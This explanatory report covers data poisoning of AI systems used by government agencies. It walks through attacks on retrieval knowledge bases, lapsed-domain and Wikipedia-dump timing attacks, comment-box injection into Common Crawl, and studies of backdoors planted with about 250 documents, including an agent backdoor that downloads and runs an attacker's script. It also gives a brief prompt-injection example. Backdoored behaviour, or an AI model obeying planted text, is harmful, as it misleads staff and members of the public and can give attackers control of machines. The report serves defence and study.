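# Data poisoning of retrieval knowledge bases and fine-tuning data in government AI

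## How government AI systems take in documents and training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting or altering of text that an AI system will learn from or look up, to change its behaviour. The attacker does not have to break into the system. Writing or altering text in a place where the system's builders will later collect it can be enough. The idea is older than chatbots. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, compares it to the link farms that once skewed search rankings and to organised editing campaigns on Wikipedia. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, give data poisoning more reach because they learn from enormous amounts of text and often look up more before each answer.

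American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). Some of these systems help staff decide what a member of the public is owed, including a chatbot at the Social Security Administration (SSA). The agency's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, described it at a conference in June 2026, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Employees had struggled to find policy guidance in the agency's old systems and sometimes resorted to Google, so SSA loaded its policy documents into a searchable database and connected it to a language model. The chatbot answers questions in ordinary English and links to the policy. Frontline staff use it daily while serving customers, and other SSA applications can also call on it.

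### From source to answer

Suppose a claims representative asks this kind of assistant whether a woman who was overpaid benefits can ask the agency to waive repayment. Several bodies of text affect the reply, and most of them existed long before her visit.

The oldest is the text used to train the model itself. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a vendor feeds the model a vast collection of text, mostly from the web. The model predicts the next fragment of each passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right fragment more likely next time. The finished model consists of these weights, not a set of documents that someone could search for a bad page. Agencies usually buy models that are already pretrained. For example, an earlier SSA staff chatbot, separate from the policy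 tool, ran on an OpenAI model that nobody had trained or fine-tuned on SSA data, according to a news report quoted in Social Security News' *Chatbot For SSA Employees* (2025).

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An agency that wanted replies in the style of its own letters might collect a few thousand questions with approved answers and train the model on those. Vendors also have people rate the model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kind those people preferred. Some government systems have no agency fine-tuning set. The inventory entry for *Ask HR Policy*, an assistant at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists no training or fine-tuning, only personnel policies for the model to consult.

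Where a fine-tuning set exists, it is a convenient place to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a name or a form number. If every training example that mentions one obscure form number ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever that number appears and to answer normally otherwise. An ordinary test set will not contain the number, so the model will pass. Hershkovitz distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning, which distorts answers on one chosen subject, and from untargeted poisoning, which makes the model worse in general. Hershkovitz also acknowledges in the memorandum that attacks through these training stages remain largely theoretical for deployed language models.

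The SSA tool's own documents enter by a different route, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In this design, the system first searches a document store, called the knowledge base, and the model then answers from the passages found. To prepare the knowledge base, software cuts each document into chunks, short pieces of perhaps a few paragraphs that it stores and retrieves separately. A second model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so that a computer can measure how similar two passages are.

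When the claims representative types her question, the system embeds that as well and compares it with every chunk. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and c is the embedding of a chunk. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. A value near 1 means the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means the question and the chunk have little to do with each other. The system keeps the few chunks with the highest values, for example five. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks by how well they answer the question. The software then pastes the remaining chunks into the language model's input next to the question, and the language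 model writes its reply.

That formula doesn't measure whether a chunk is true. A chunk with an invented deadline for waiver requests can score as high as the genuine rule, or higher if it is worded more like the question. The link under the answer is a safeguard against a model that makes things up, since the representative can click it and read the policy. It protects her much less against text planted in the knowledge base, because the link then leads to a document that matches the answer.

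### Who controls the text

| Stage | Text that enters | Who writes it | Who lets it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, encyclopaedias, scraped collections | Anyone who can publish online | Dataset curators and the model vendor |
| Fine-tuning and feedback | Example questions and answers, ratings | Agency staff, contractors, paid annotators | Vendor, integrator or agency |
| Knowledge base | Manuals, memos and, in some systems, outside submissions | Agency offices, other agencies, sometimes the public | Agency and integrator |
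| Answering | The question and the retrieved chunks | The user and the authors of the documents | Search settings, usually the integrator's work |

The integrator is the contractor that connects a vendor's model to an agency's documents. The answers carry the agency's name, but the agency does not fully control any row in the table, except perhaps the third.

Security officials call this arrangement a supply chain, by analogy with car parts that pass through several factories before assembly. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, treats the data behind an AI system as a component in such a chain. The analogy is most useful for explaining how problems pass from one model to the next. Inaccurate material can compromise the model trained on it and then any model that someone builds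 on that one. An agency may therefore be affected by a bad dataset without ever having held a copy of it.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the retrieval half of the chain into six stages: raw sources, indexing into chunks and embeddings, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the model's input, generation, and delivery of the answer along with any later repair. Its central observation is that an attacker can steer the output without changing the model or the question. Of the 64 attack studies it covers, 42 examine attacks that start by planting content before retrieval, whereas only 4 of the 56 defence studies work mainly on the integrity of the knowledge base. These figures count papers and don't measure how often attackers target real systems, but they suggest that researchers have found the document store easier to attack than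 to defend.

The meaning of "poisoning" is not quite settled. Hershkovitz first defines it as an attack on training but later includes contaminated retrieval stores. The broader definition suits a benefits assistant better, because the representative gets the same wrong answer whether the training data or the retrieval store was contaminated.

### Faults that resemble poisoning

An honest mistake can produce the same wrong answer as an attack. If a policy writer mistypes a dollar limit, the chatbot repeats it. The sentence could be identical to one an attacker would have planted, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether the error was deliberate. A mistake only needs correcting, but a planted passage also calls for a search through everything else its author could reach. Careless errors can also hide deliberate ones. Hershkovitz cites research by Ahler and colleagues on Amazon Mechanical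 Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, which found 25 to 35 per cent of responses suspicious or unreliable. Most of these are presumably due to haste, but a few deliberately false labels would be hard to pick out among them.

Outdated documents are a different problem because they were once correct. An online file list at SSA shows the titles of current emergency messages, which are short-notice instructions to staff, alongside archived titles from the same series and from the agency's operating manual. If an ingestion script takes in both, the assistant may quote a rule that the agency withdrew years ago. No authenticity check would catch the archived text, because SSA did write it.

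Data drift is a gradual mismatch between what a system learned and what it now receives. NSA gives the example of an upstream data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. Its rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely an attack. This is reasonable as a first alarm, but for benefits work it seems prone to both false alarms and missed attacks. When Congress repealed two provisions that had reduced some pensioners' benefits, SSA had to issue new instructions, and a monitor would have detected a sudden shift in both documents and questions even though there was no attacker. A patient attacker can make small edits over months, and a backdoor produces no change until someone supplies the trigger.

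Prompt injection is the attack that people most often confuse with poisoning. It means planting instructions where a model will read them, so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator or user. For example, an injected memo might contain a line telling the assistant to disregard other documents and refuse every waiver question. This works because models do not reliably separate material to read from instructions to follow. A poisoned memo might instead state falsely that waiver requests expire after ten days, which works because the model treats the statement as evidence.

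A single document can combine knowledge poisoning with prompt injection. Xu and colleagues list several attacks, including *Phantom* and *ConfusedPilot*, that plant a passage containing commands in the store. They class these as knowledge poisoning because the planting comes first. Their survey also explains why a defence against injection is only a partial answer. A detector may catch the command once the passage reaches the model, but it does not keep bad passages out of the store, and it has no command to catch when a passage is simply false.

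### Four attackers

How much data poisoning matters to an agency depends on who can add to or change the text its AI systems use. The least equipped attacker is an outsider who can only publish text, by editing a wiki, putting up a web page or sending a document to a public portal, and then wait for a system to take it in. This attacker can reach pretraining collections and any knowledge base with open ingestion, meaning that it takes in text from sources outsiders can write to, with little or no check before use. The attacker should not be able to reach a knowledge base that holds only SSA's own policy documents, provided that its ingestion script takes in nothing else.

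A forger gets around that limit by passing text off as an agency's. The forgery may be an altered copy of a genuine memo, a site with a lookalike address, or new content at an old address that people still trust. Hershkovitz describes attackers who buy lapsed web domains and replace their content, while the dataset's index still points to the same addresses. A reader who judges by letterhead or link will accept the forgery, but comparing it with the issuing office's original would expose it.

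A compromised supplier is further up the supply chain and may be a data broker, an annotation contractor, a model vendor, or the public repository from which an integrator downloads a model. The supplier may have done the poisoning itself or been attacked by someone else. Attackers have also uploaded models under names nearly identical to well-known ones, hoping that a hurried developer will download the wrong file. A single successful attack can reach many customers at once, and each customer will have a contract and an invoice showing that the data or model came from the expected source.

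Another possible attacker is an insider with valid credentials, who may be an employee, a contractor, or an intruder using a stolen account. The system cannot easily tell these apart. An insider at a benefits agency could change one paragraph of the waiver policy through the normal editing screen, and the change log would record the edit as authorised. Hershkovitz adds a newer kind of insider, the AI agent with standing access to internal data, which an adversary could take over and use to filter or alter what it collects. Of the four types of attacker, the insider needs the least technical skill and has the shortest route to the SSA-style knowledge base.

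### Persistence and repair

If the agency discovers a false paragraph on waivers in a knowledge base, it can delete the document, remove its chunks and embeddings, and restore the correct version. Later queries will then draw on the correct text, without any retraining. Until the agency does this, any similar query from any user or connected application can retrieve the false paragraph. Deletion doesn't help claimants whom staff have already turned away, so the agency also needs a record of which answers relied on the document.

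Poisoned training data is harder to fix. Correcting the live web page does not help, because training datasets are built from snapshots, and the bad version stays in a snapshot for as long as developers reuse it. Adding good data can dilute a small amount of poison, but NSA notes that this works only during training. Hershkovitz judges methods for making a model unlearn particular material to be immature and costly. The remaining option is retraining, and how much work that takes depends on when the poison entered. If it entered during fine-tuning, an agency that kept the vendor's original model and its own list of examples can remove the bad examples and fine-tune again. If it entered during pretraining, only the vendor can redo the work, and the agency can in practice only wait or switch models.

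A bad document in a retrieval knowledge base can also affect fine-tuning data, which makes its errors harder to remove. Agencies and vendors may save a chatbot's exchanges and later use the ones that look good as fine-tuning examples. If some of those answers repeated the false waiver rule, the next version of the model learns it, and deleting the original memo no longer removes it.

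## How outsiders get text into web-scale training data

To poison a pretraining set from outside, an attacker has to get text into a collection that someone else assembles, usually without knowing which pages the curators will take. In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers assumed that the attacker could already alter the data, and studied the resulting damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an attacker to insert text, both of which exploit how curators publish large datasets.

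Some curators publish only a list of web addresses, which saves storage and avoids some privacy and copyright problems. Developers then download the content themselves, so the dataset is vulnerable to changes made to those pages after the list is published. Other curators publish a snapshot, a stored copy of a site's content at one time, which is vulnerable to changes made just before it is taken.

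### Buying an address on the list

Carlini and colleagues call the attack on lists split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later downloader get different content from the same address. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, lists the addresses of about 400 million pictures, each with a caption. The list is public, so an attacker can find the lapsed domains that Hershkovitz describes, buy the ones that hosted the most pictures per dollar, and put new pictures at the old addresses. A developer who downloads the dataset afterward receives the new pictures with the captions that the curator recorded years ago. The attacker doesn't need to know when the download will happen, but does need to keep paying for the domains until then.

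Outsiders can cheaply gain control of part of a web-scale dataset by buying lapsed domains that it links to. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets and priced the lapsed ones. Control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, cost less than $60 a year. For COYO-700M, a similar dataset, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 per cent on the day of its release. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed in that time.

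Poisoning an old list only matters if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 pictures and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen picture for 60 per cent of the targets.

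They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, meaning a domain that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in a dataset whose original images they still had. Its new owner was a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no case in LAION-400M.

Buying lapsed domains poses less risk to a chatbot that answers benefits questions than the low price suggests. All ten datasets consisted of pictures, and in the captioned ones the buyer of a lapsed domain controls the picture but not the caption. Text collections mostly come as stored copies, so a lapsed domain only gives the buyer one more website on which to publish before the next crawl. A vendor whose model reads scanned forms has more reason to worry, because such models are trained on pictures.

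Curators have fixed part of the problem. Six datasets now include a hash, a digital fingerprint, for each image, and the researchers added an option to the popular download tool img2dataset that rejects files whose hashes don't match. Developers who leave the option off are still exposed, as are users of three large datasets released without hashes after the paper first circulated. LAION, the organisation behind LAION-400M, has since issued a cleaned list called Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. The list includes a hash for each link, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

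### Editing just before a snapshot

AI developers normally get Wikipedia's text from its regular dumps, which are snapshots of the whole encyclopaedia, because Wikipedia forbids copying the live site for this purpose. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the dump program reaches the page. But if a false sentence is there when the program copies the page, it stays in that dump even if a volunteer removes it from the site five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this timing "frontrunning poisoning".

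In 2022 the timing was easy to work out. Dumps of the English edition started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, and each copied its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. The whole job took nearly a day, at much the same pace each time, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published its progress live. An attacker could therefore estimate when a program would reach article i:

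t(i) ≈ t(start) + [t_prev(i) − t_prev(start)]

Here t is a time in the coming dump and t_prev is the matching time in the previous one. If a program copied an article five hours into the last dump, it would probably copy it about five hours into the next one. Most of these estimates were right to within half an hour.

An edit must be made before the article is copied into the dump, but not so early that editors have time to revert it. Carlini and colleagues combined the errors in their timing predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors reverted changes. About a third of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker who chose the best moment would get 6.5 per cent of edits into the dump. The estimate was cautious because it counted an edit only if it came before the earliest moment at which a program could have copied the article and lasted until the latest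 such moment. They made no test edits, which they considered unethical.

It seems more useful to read the 6.5 per cent figure as the average chance that a single edit succeeds, roughly one in fifteen. NSA repeats it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but that would take an edit to every article, and Carlini and colleagues expect blocked addresses and limits on editing speed to stop anyone from getting that far. An attacker who cares about one subject can repeat the edit after each reversion or wait for the next dump, and an article about overpayment waivers presumably has fewer people watching it than one about a president. Of 35 smaller language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because their dumps ran more predictably. The median estimate was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent.

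Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia copy articles in random order, or delay each dump and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. By their figures for English Wikipedia, giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no fix.

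Wikimedia now directs users of the old dumps to a newer kind of export and describes its snapshots as monthly, but it is hard to say how much this helps. The 6.5 per cent figure is based on the schedule and copying order of 2022, so a current figure would require new measurements. Monthly snapshots may still be predictable enough for an attacker to target.

A developer can also avoid the public dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers bulk copies on a schedule the customer controls and a live stream of every change, according to its page *hugging face dataset*. If the customer keeps the copy date private, an attacker can't time an edit for it. The stream delivers the vandal's edit as well as the reversion, so it only protects developers who wait for the reversion before they train.

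### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia also makes up less of the training text than it once did. It supplied more than 75 per cent of the words that trained BERT, an early language model. It accounts for only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). About 97 per cent of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied in bulk. The NSA warns that a collection of this kind has no trusted curator to catch malicious edits and no original version against which to check a hash.

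Graf and colleagues studied what they call third-party content injection, a way to plant material in that much larger body of text. The attacker needs only software that finds comment boxes on web pages and posts in them, not a website or inside knowledge of anyone's training data. Under a blog post about Social Security overpayments, for example, the software might post a question about waivers and an answer that gives a false ten-day deadline. If a crawler copies the page and the developer's cleaning software leaves the comment in, the false deadline becomes training data.

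HALFLIFE is their method for estimating how often that would happen. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given". A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after software converts the page to plain text, and it is not filtered if the page then passes the developer's quality checks.

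To estimate how readily outsiders could inject text into training data, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found a comment system on 3.4 per cent of them. Because posting on live sites might have harmed the people who run and use them, they worked on saved copies of the pages, replacing existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the text extractor that Dolma 3's developers used, which removes menus and other boilerplate. It kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

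They then applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. An English-language filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of the pages that passed both, leaving 5.5 per cent. The full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent.

An attacker who wants n poisoned pages in the final collection must therefore try about n / 0.0013 pages. Graf and colleagues take n = 250, the number of documents that Souly and colleagues (2025) found sufficient to plant a backdoor. That comes to roughly 190,000 attempted postings:

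| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries a page | – | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| Page survives filtering | 5.5% | about 250 |

Most attempts fail because the page has no comment system, and software can detect this and move on. That leaves about 6,500 comments to post, which is not many for an automated spammer.

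However, in a larger tally from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found that 23 per cent of pages with comment systems (84,429 of 372,883) accepted posts without an account. If the other rates hold, an attacker who never registers would have to try about 840,000 pages to place the same 6,500 comments.

The number of comments an attacker needs for a particular effect is a better guide to the threat than the share of Common Crawl an attacker could reach. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more text than Dolma 3 takes from all of Wikipedia. This is true in terms of documents, but an attacker would reach 0.13 per cent only by trying every page in the archive.

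### What gets through

An advertiser can pay a network to place material on thousands of other people's pages, so Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on advertisements and found that they did not work as a route into training data. Of more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, 92.9 per cent were empty placeholders, and none held a text advertisement. The network fills a slot only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores pages without running it. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the code. About three-quarters of the slots became embedded frames, whose content is not part of the main page's text. A few slots contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. The analysis excluded sponsored articles and other advertising that site owners approve themselves.

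The filters remove most pages with planted comments, but apparently not because of those comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, against 5.5 per cent for pages with planted ones, and Graf and colleagues don't treat the difference as significant. One comment that passed asserted that gravity does not exist in Australia. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but this did not significantly improve survival. Both results make sense if the filters score the page as a whole, because a 37-word comment is usually a small part of it.

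Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether several kinds of poison survive this step by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish meant to make a model babble survived in only 1.2 per cent of documents, while plain claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. In poison meant to make a model give harmful answers, the harmful text survived in 70 per cent of documents but the trigger in only 6.7 per cent.

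Souly's threshold of 250 documents is for backdoors, which are useless without their triggers, so if a developer trained only on rewritten text and 6.7 per cent of the triggers survived, the attacker would have to try about 2.8 million pages instead of 190,000. A false waiver deadline has no trigger and would probably survive rewriting far more often. But an attacker cannot use the backdoor threshold to work out how many repetitions a plain falsehood needs. Graf and colleagues shifted the preferences of small models with planted claims, though they set the dose as a share of the training text, not as a number of pages.

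### What the estimate leaves out

HALFLIFE does not account for moderators, who may hold a stranger's comment for approval or delete it, or for spam filters, which may block it. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their sample, with anonymous comments switched on, and all three of their automated methods worked. They acknowledge that protections on a site's server, which don't show in a saved page, could make the estimate too high. If moderators and spam filters stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would have to submit about 65,000 comments instead of 6,500. This would be easier to notice, but software could still do it.

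The formula also has no term for timing. The sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already copied, but a new comment will be copied only if it is still there when the crawler returns to that page.

HALFLIFE counts a page as poisoned if it contains one planted comment. A long article with 37 planted words at the bottom is presumably less effective than a document written for the purpose, so 250 such articles might not be enough.

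The largest unknown is probably how commercial laboratories process the text they collect. The 5.5 per cent figure applies to one openly published set of filters, and a laboratory's own crawlers and filters may be stricter or looser. Stripping out all comments before training, one of the remedies Graf and colleagues suggest, would close this route almost completely. NSA's advice for web-crawled data, to trust only what appears on many different sites, would give less protection here, because mass commenting can make one claim appear on many sites.

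Some indirect evidence suggests that harmful web material gets past commercial filters. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) compared the domains of malicious web addresses that commercial models had generated. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had 2,689 malicious domains in common, an overlap of about 75 per cent. The paper suggests that the companies gathered their training data independently but from the same public web. However, the scammers were presumably after human visitors, and some of the domains may have been harmless when crawlers copied them and turned malicious later. The overlap therefore doesn't provide a figure for a commercial laboratory that is comparable to Dolma 3's 5.5 per cent.

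## What poisoned pretraining data does to a model

Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 documents from an experiment on how much poison a pretraining set must contain before the model learns a backdoor. Earlier researchers had usually set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share soon becomes more than an outsider could plausibly write. In that experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents.

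### 250 documents and one trigger

The researchers, who came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

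Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of a real one. Then came the trigger, a short tag, followed by several hundred tokens picked at random. A model that learns the pattern writes normally until it meets the tag and then produces gibberish. To check for this, the researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

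perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable, and random tokens have very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as working if it raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one did not protect it.

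These three doses alone don't quite support the claim "near-constant". The true threshold could have risen from 110 documents in the smallest model to 240 in the largest, and the final results would look the same. The training curves are better evidence because, in the runs with 500 documents, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the behavior to plant because they could measure it immediately after pretraining, not because it is the most harmful option. If a benefits office's assistant produced gibberish whenever a certain form number came up, it would be a nuisance, but staff would notice at once.

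### Why more clean text may not dilute the poison

The training software adjusts the weights in steps, using one batch of documents at a time. Suppose a dataset has D documents, a batch holds B of them, and the attacker's n documents lie scattered at random. The average number of poisoned documents in a batch is then

n × B / D

When this is far below 1, nearly every poisoned document is the only poisoned one in its batch, and the model takes about n steps toward the backdoor. Doubling D doubles the number of clean steps but leaves the number of poisoned steps unchanged.

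Training on clean documents could still undo what the model learned from poisoned ones, but probably only slowly, because clean documents don't contain the trigger and so don't directly contradict what it learned. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them.

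A second set of experiments fits the idea that the number of steps matters. The researchers took a published halfway state of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed pretraining from there. The poisoned documents switched from English to German after a trigger. The share of poison varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but models trained on the same number of poisoned documents switched language about equally often. When the researchers packed many poisoned documents into the same batch, they needed more of them to produce the switch, as one would expect if the model learns once per batch.

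They also poisoned Pythia about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and almost at the end. With the learning rate held equal, the backdoor took hold after four fully poisoned batches each time, however much clean text the model had already trained on. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 passages, so four contain about 4,100. Filling whole batches with poisoned passages raises the number needed, so this figure is not directly comparable with 250. It is still a reason not to treat 250 as a constant for every backdoor and delivery method.

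### What later training removes

Vendors continue to train a model after it has processed the last poisoned document. When Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate (here, the share of triggered prompts that produced German) fell slowly from nearly 100 per cent. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and don't claim to know why. In a related run, clean training also made the model stop responding to strings that merely resembled the trigger. A backdoor planted early may therefore become weaker but also harder to find by accident.

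They then simulated the stage at which a vendor trains a model to behave well. Training on two thousand German questions with English answers nearly eliminated Pythia's backdoor. This was a fairly easy test, because the examples showed almost the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A vendor who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot deliberately write such examples. General safety training might still remove a backdoor that produces harmful answers, because vendors already train against those.

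Souly and colleagues did not run this test on the gibberish models. They cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which gibberish backdoors survived later training but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. They acknowledge that they have not demonstrated an attack that works from start to finish.

### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues tested poison without a trigger by trying to make models prefer one company to a rival: Citroën to Renault, Boeing to Airbus, or Pfizer to Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. In the test, they compared the probability the model gave a favourable answer with the probability it gave the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would favour each company about half the time, and the clean models came close,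 at 51 to 57 per cent.

The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. They then instruction-tuned each model on data that contained no poison. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning on example requests and good replies that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows the rise in preference for the favoured company, in percentage points over a clean model of the same size.

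| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

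Every dose had an effect before tuning, but most of that effect was gone afterwards. At the highest dose, the larger models lost a larger share of it, with the smallest model keeping about 40 per cent of its shift and the largest about 14 per cent. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so the remaining shift in the larger models could be partly noise.

These results come from poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried plain questions and answers, and unlabelled text, which both look more like real comments. At the highest dose, each of the three formats moved the largest untuned model by 18 or 19 points. After tuning, the question-and-answer version still had an effect of 2.2 points, while the unlabelled version had none.

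The table also allows a rough check on the fixed-number idea. Graf and colleagues trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model read about 260,000 poisoned tokens at 0.01 per cent, and the 709-million-parameter model read about 284,000 at 0.001 per cent. Before tuning, the two models shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively, although the larger model's dataset was 11 times the size. Other pairs match less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the largest by 11.2. Even so, the amount of poison seems to predict the shift better than its share of the data does, at least until instruction tuning removes most of the shift.

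### Could 250 comments corrupt a frontier model?

There isn't yet enough evidence to conclude that 250 blog comments in the training data can corrupt the most advanced commercial models, though the two papers together suggest it.

Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments in the HALFLIFE analysis averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 poisoned tokens, a thirtieth of the number in Souly's experiment. If the number of tokens is what matters, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the final dataset, which at HALFLIFE's survival rates means posting some 220,000 comments instead of 6,500. If the number of training steps matters more, short comments might work nearly as well as long documents. Souly and colleagues varied how many documents they planted but did not compare short ones with long ones, so their results don't show which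 matters more.

The content differs too. A 37-word comment is too short to hold several hundred random tokens, and gibberish wouldn't help an attacker spread a false waiver deadline. The fixed number is probably possible because clean text never mentions the trigger. But agency pages, legal aid sites and news articles all describe the real waiver rules, and the more of them the model is trained on, the more they compete with the false deadline. An obscure rule might be easier to falsify because fewer pages state it. Neither experiment tested a claim of this kind.

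The closest direct evidence comes from the lowest dose in the preference experiment. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, that dose was about 520,000 tokens, or as much text as 10,000 comments. It shifted the tuned model's preference between two rival companies by 2.3 points. The model was small by current standards, and the dose was about 40 times what 250 comments would supply.

Whether these results hold for larger models and datasets is also uncertain. The largest dataset Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens. Dolma, an earlier version of the open collection that Graf and colleagues studied, had three trillion, more than 11 times as many. Nothing in the experiments suggests that attackers need more poisoned documents once models exceed 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as datasets grow, because an attacker has more places to insert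 the same few documents. That follows if the number of documents needed stays flat, which nobody can confirm without training a much larger model on poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues have shown that 250 long, purpose-written documents can plant a crude backdoor in a freshly pretrained model of up to 13 billion parameters. Planting opinions in a finished assistant would probably take far more than 250 comments.

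### Backdoors that run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced the effects of poisoned pretraining data further, into a finished agent, a model that issues commands to a computer instead of only writing replies. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time, so a single backdoor would give them lasting access to the user's machine.

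They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then trained each model in three further stages on clean data: worked examples, preferred answers, and command-line tasks with a reward for success. They tried two kinds of trigger: an ordinary file path that could appear in a user's own request, and a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The table gives the results for the more effective of their two poison designs.

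| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

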